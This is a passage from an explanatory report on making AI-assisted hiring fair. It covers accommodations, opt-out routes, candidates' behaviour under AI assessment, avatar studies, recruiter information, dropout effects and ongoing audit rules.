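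Editing lets applicants correct transcription errors, a benefit these ratings don't measure. The deaf applicant whose "didn't" became "did" could have fixed the error in seconds. The employer should keep the recording and the original transcript so that a person can check whether an edit corrected a transcription error or added a new claim.

Some candidates need a different way to communicate. A deaf candidate may want a person to type captions, or may prefer to sign and have an interpreter voice the answers. Someone who stammers may prefer to write. The law sometimes requires employers to provide these options, but offering them to everyone spares candidates from having to disclose a disability. The job limits what can change. A software engineer can write every answer, while a telephone agent can write the interview answers but still has to take the test call, with any adjustments they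 need.

The sources contain no trial that compares scores for spoken, written and signed answers. An employer can run a small one by having people who are comfortable in two of these channels answer similar questions in both. If the same people average 3.9 in writing and 3.4 in sign, the interpreting, the scoring or the time limit may be causing the gap. Narrow scoring items should make scores more comparable, since a scorer can answer "Did the candidate say what they did next?" in the same way for speech, writing and sign.

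Forms exclude people too. He et al. propose free-text fields for facts that a menu can't hold, such as a university missing from the database or the reason for a gap in employment. They warn that candidates may exploit these fields. Free text also reintroduces writing style, which the form had removed. A human reviewer should therefore use the text to correct the record, for example by adding the university, and pass only the corrected record to the scorer.

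Writing help is the best-tested change. In the trial by Wiles and colleagues, software that corrected errors helped newcomers find work, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Employers can build similar help into their application forms to reach people who don't already use such tools. Correcting spelling and grammar is safer than writing the answer, because tools that wrote whole letters on Freelancer.com made the letters less informative.

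#### Opting out of automated scoring

A candidate who refuses automated scoring needs an equally quick route with the same pass mark. Evaluators shouldn't see which route a candidate took, as in the separate stages that He and colleagues propose.

Hiding a candidate's choice of route doesn't make the two routes equal. To compare them, the employer can have the recruiters on the other route also score 100 candidates who accepted automated scoring. If the software passes 50 of them and the recruiters pass 35, opting out lowers a candidate's chance of passing by 15 percentage points on average.

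### When candidates know that software will judge them

Candidates also adapt to what they think the evaluator wants. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, in which those who expected AI to judge them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

In a pilot, the researchers advertised the same event-planning job twice on the freelance site Upwork, stating in one advert that an AI would assess applications and in the other that a person would. Applicants to the AI advert rated themselves as more analytical, averaging 4.41 on a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), compared with 4.02 for the other advert. The researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw which advert, but controlled experiments gave the same result.

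In one study, people rated how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 out of 7 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. The researchers calculated that if an employer selected everyone who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get through only if an AI assessed them. Some of that 27% would occur anyway, because people answer slightly differently on different days. The shifts in average rating are also modest, and the researchers did not measure who got hired in a real process.

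The effect was stronger among younger people and was not significant above about age 62. If a scorer rewards an analytical manner, older candidates will lose out for not adapting to it, but if it rewards warmth, younger candidates will lose out for hiding theirs.

Candidates seem to change how they present themselves because of what they believe AI values. When Goergen and colleagues asked candidates to write down how their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the candidates presented themselves much as they did to a human assessor. Telling them that a human would make the final decision reduced the shift but didn't remove it. An employer that discloses only that it uses AI may therefore distort the answers it gets. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*, published by the American Association for Physician Leadership, advises employers to say exactly what the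 AI evaluates. For the telephone job, the employer could say, "We look for what you did to solve the customer's problem. We don't score your accent or how confident you sound", provided that it has tested that this is true.

### Feeling fairly treated and being fairly treated

Some interview platforms use an avatar, an animated interviewer with a human face. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) tested whether the avatar's appearance affects how fair the process seems. They had 215 Black and white participants interview for a customer-support job with a Black or white, male or female avatar. After about three minutes of questions, the avatar rejected everyone with the same scripted message.

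People whose avatar was of another race agreed more strongly that their ethnicity had affected their treatment (2.19 out of 5, against 1.82). On average, people rated the fairness of the outcome about 2.9 when the avatar shared both their race and gender or neither, and about 2.6 when it shared only one. Their trust in the avatar didn't depend on the match.

Everyone got the same rejection whatever they said, so these differences in feeling can't reflect differences in the decision. They are also small enough that they might not recur. Biswas, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!*, found no effect of the avatar's race or gender on perceived fairness among 218 people. The participants' own identity mattered more, with Black men rating the process 6.09 out of 7 for fairness and white women 5.28. That experiment didn't test the effect of matching avatars to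 participants or how people reacted to a rejection, which may explain why the results differ. Neither study gives an employer good reason to match avatars to candidates, which would mean asking for each person's race and using it to treat people differently.

A hiring process can also feel fair when it isn't. Research suggests that applicants judge fairness by things they can observe, such as consistent questions, a chance to show their skills, an explanation and respectful treatment. An employer can provide all of these and still use a scorer that marks down hedging, because candidates can't see how the same answer would have scored without it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about two studies by Zhou and colleagues. A manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions, but the studies don't show that the reviewed decisions were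 fairer or more accurate.

Employers should still ask candidates how fair the process felt, because people who feel badly treated may leave, and their complaints can suggest what to test. But a good survey result can't replace a matched-pair test.

### Structured interviews and reasons for decisions

For interviews held by people, using a structured format has the strongest evidence. Orji cites a 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues in which scores from structured interviews had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. As a rough illustration, if an employer picks the better-scoring half of its candidates, about 64 of every 100 people it picks would be above-average performers with a correlation of 0.42, compared with about 56 with a correlation of 0.19.

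Those figures concern prediction, not style penalties, and a recruiter who asks everyone the same questions can still dislike an accent. An early impression may have affected later scores in the Monash experiment, where recruiters gave similar scores to all five answers. This is less likely if recruiters score each answer before hearing the next. If interviews are recorded, a different recruiter can score each question, which limits the effect further. In a five-question interview, one person's reaction to a voice then affects only a fifth of the total score.

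He and colleagues propose nudges, which are software prompts that ask recruiters to reflect on why they are selecting or rejecting someone. AI could tailor these by pointing out when a recruiter applies a criterion inconsistently. They also suggest similar prompts for the people who label training data, so that a résumé's font doesn't influence the labels a model learns from.

Nobody has tested these particular nudges, and a prompt that appears after the decision may only lead recruiters to type an excuse such as "not a strong communicator". The software could instead ask for the evidence before it accepts a score, and reject reasons that don't refer to an item on the task list. To test this, the employer can give the prompt to a random half of its recruiters and compare the two halves' style penalties on the same matched pairs. It should also check that recruiters with the prompt still prefer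 the stronger answers.

### What to show recruiters

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Race, Gender and Beauty*, had 206 people choose whom to hire for a maths task over 12 rounds. They saw photos of the candidates and earned a bonus for each hard question that one randomly picked hire had answered correctly. A third of them saw no information about past performance, a third also saw each candidate's score on an easier test, and a third saw how men and women in general had scored on that test. The researchers drew the photos at random within each gender, so race and looks gave no information about ability.

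The table shows the researchers' estimates of how much more or less often hirers chose one kind of candidate than an otherwise similar one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| What hirers saw | Black vs white | Asian vs white | Women vs men | Each extra point of attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos only | +2% | +35%* | +43%* | +27%* |
| Photos and each person's score | −16% | −7% | +95%* | +3% |
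| Photos and scores by gender | −32%* | +43%* | +52%* | +17%* |

Showing hirers individual scores removed the advantage of attractive candidates and of Asian candidates. Leung and colleagues say that the scores also erased the difference between Black and white candidates, but the evidence for that is weak. Hirers who saw only photos showed no such difference, and the 16% gap among those who saw scores is too uncertain to tell whether there was a real penalty. The preference for women grew when hirers saw scores, perhaps because participants guessed that the experiment was about gender and overcorrected.

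The figures by gender did the most harm, and they did it by putting people at a disadvantage because of their race. The researchers suspect that comparing men with women led hirers to think in terms of groups. Employers should therefore be wary of giving recruiters remarks such as "applicants from this region tend to struggle on the phone", even if they are true on average.

Longer lists of candidates may also increase racial bias. Hirers chose Black candidates about 7% less often than white candidates when picking from two people, a difference that could be due to chance, and 25% less often when picking from eight. Recruiters could compare a few candidates at a time, but the employer would need to assign candidates to batches at random.

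This experiment simulated hiring for a maths job and used photos, so it doesn't show that facts about individual candidates reduce penalties for accent or wording. But a field experiment in *Better Together* suggests that recruiters choose differently when they have evidence of skill. The researchers had 1,108 applicants for technical jobs take an AI interview and gave only some recruiters the resulting report, which rated each skill. Of the candidates those recruiters shortlisted, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted by recruiters who saw only résumés and résumé scores. Recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker résumé scores.

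An employer could test whether showing recruiters a candidate's work-sample result reduces accent bias. Recruiters would rate recordings that differ only in accent, with and without the result beside them. If the accent penalty fell from, say, 12 points to 5 when the result was visible, showing it would be worthwhile.

### Who applies and who drops out

All these checks leave out people who never receive a score. An interface can discourage people from applying or drive them away partway through. He and colleagues call for employers to measure "input fairness", which means checking who is in the applicant pool as well as how the system treats them.

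In *Better Together*, about 75% of the people invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview didn't complete it. Gender, education, experience and résumé quality were all linked to dropping out, but together they explained less than 1% of the variation. Motivation may explain much of the rest. Five months later, 16% of those who hadn't completed the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed it and failed. Dropout alone therefore doesn't prove that an interview is unfair, but the Monash experiment found that women were less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, so employers can't assume that their own dropout is harmless.

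Drop-out can hide a bias in the scoring. Suppose two equally able groups each have 200 applicants, of whom 100 would give strong answers and 100 average ones. The scorer passes 80% of strong answers and 40% of average ones from group A, but only 65% and 25% from group B because of its accent. Group B also finds the interview more off-putting, and mostly its strongest members finish it.

| | Group A | Group B |
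|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 200 |
| Finished, with strong answers | 80 | 70 |
| Finished, with average answers | 80 | 10 |
| Passed | 64 + 32 = 96 | 45.5 + 2.5 = 48 |
| Pass rate among those who finished | 60% | 60% |
| Pass rate among those who applied | 48% | 24% |

An audit of the scores would find an impact ratio of 1. With fair scoring, though, 60 of group B's 80 finishers (75%) would have passed. The accent penalty cancelled out the advantage of having stronger finishers. Counting all applicants gives a ratio of 0.50, which shows that something is wrong, and a matched-pair test can then isolate the 15 points.

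The employer should count how many people from each group reach every step, from opening the form to finishing the last question, to find where one group drops out. If many people with older phones drop out at the camera check, the fix is technical. The employer can offer a random share of applicants a phone call or written questions instead, to find out whether the video format itself drives people away. People who never open the form leave no record, so the employer also has to compare its applicants with the qualified people in the local labour market.

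### Routine monitoring

A process that passes its tests in January may not pass in June, because vendors change models, recruiters leave and candidates learn new habits. For each application, the employer should log:

- the version of the model, its instructions and the pass mark
- the original recording or text, the transcript, and the score and quotation for each item
- any change a recruiter made to the score or outcome, with the reason and the time spent
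- the last step the candidate reached, and any technical fault
- any request for an adjustment, when the employer provided it, and any opt-out

Evaluators shouldn't have access to the last two items. Voluntary data on race, sex and disability also belong in a separate file, used only for group comparisons.

Employers should look for changes in candidates' behaviour too. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) recommend regular audits for homogenisation, where candidates all start to present themselves in the same way. If this year's answers resemble one another far more than last year's, the questions may no longer distinguish between candidates.

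The software needs a matched-pair retest after every change and perhaps every three months in between, since a vendor may not announce a change. Resubmitting the same 20 recordings each week is an easy way to detect unannounced changes. Recruiters need a retest about once a year and whenever much of the team changes.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. An employer that tests four style features every quarter runs 16 tests a year. Even if the software penalizes none of them, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is about 56%. Repeating any failed test with new pairs, and acting only if it fails again, cuts the chance of acting on a false alarm to about 4%.

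The employer should decide in advance what will make it stop, before anyone has a deadline to meet:

| What happens | What the employer does |
|---|---|
| A style penalty above a preset limit, such as 5 points, is significant in two tests | Stop using the score and review recent rejections |
| The fixed recordings get clearly different scores | Hold rejections until the vendor explains and a retest is clean |
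| One group's pass rate, counted from application, falls below 80% of the highest group's | Investigate each step; stop the one responsible if a test confirms a bias |
| The captions fail, or an agreed adjustment doesn't arrive | Cancel that candidate's result and offer a new interview |

The last row doesn't require statistical evidence, because an employer that interviews three deaf candidates a year will never have enough data to detect a pattern.

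An employer that stops using the software also needs another way to assess candidates. Recruiters working alone may penalize style more than the software does, so the employer should test its fallback on the same pairs and keep enough trained people available to run it.
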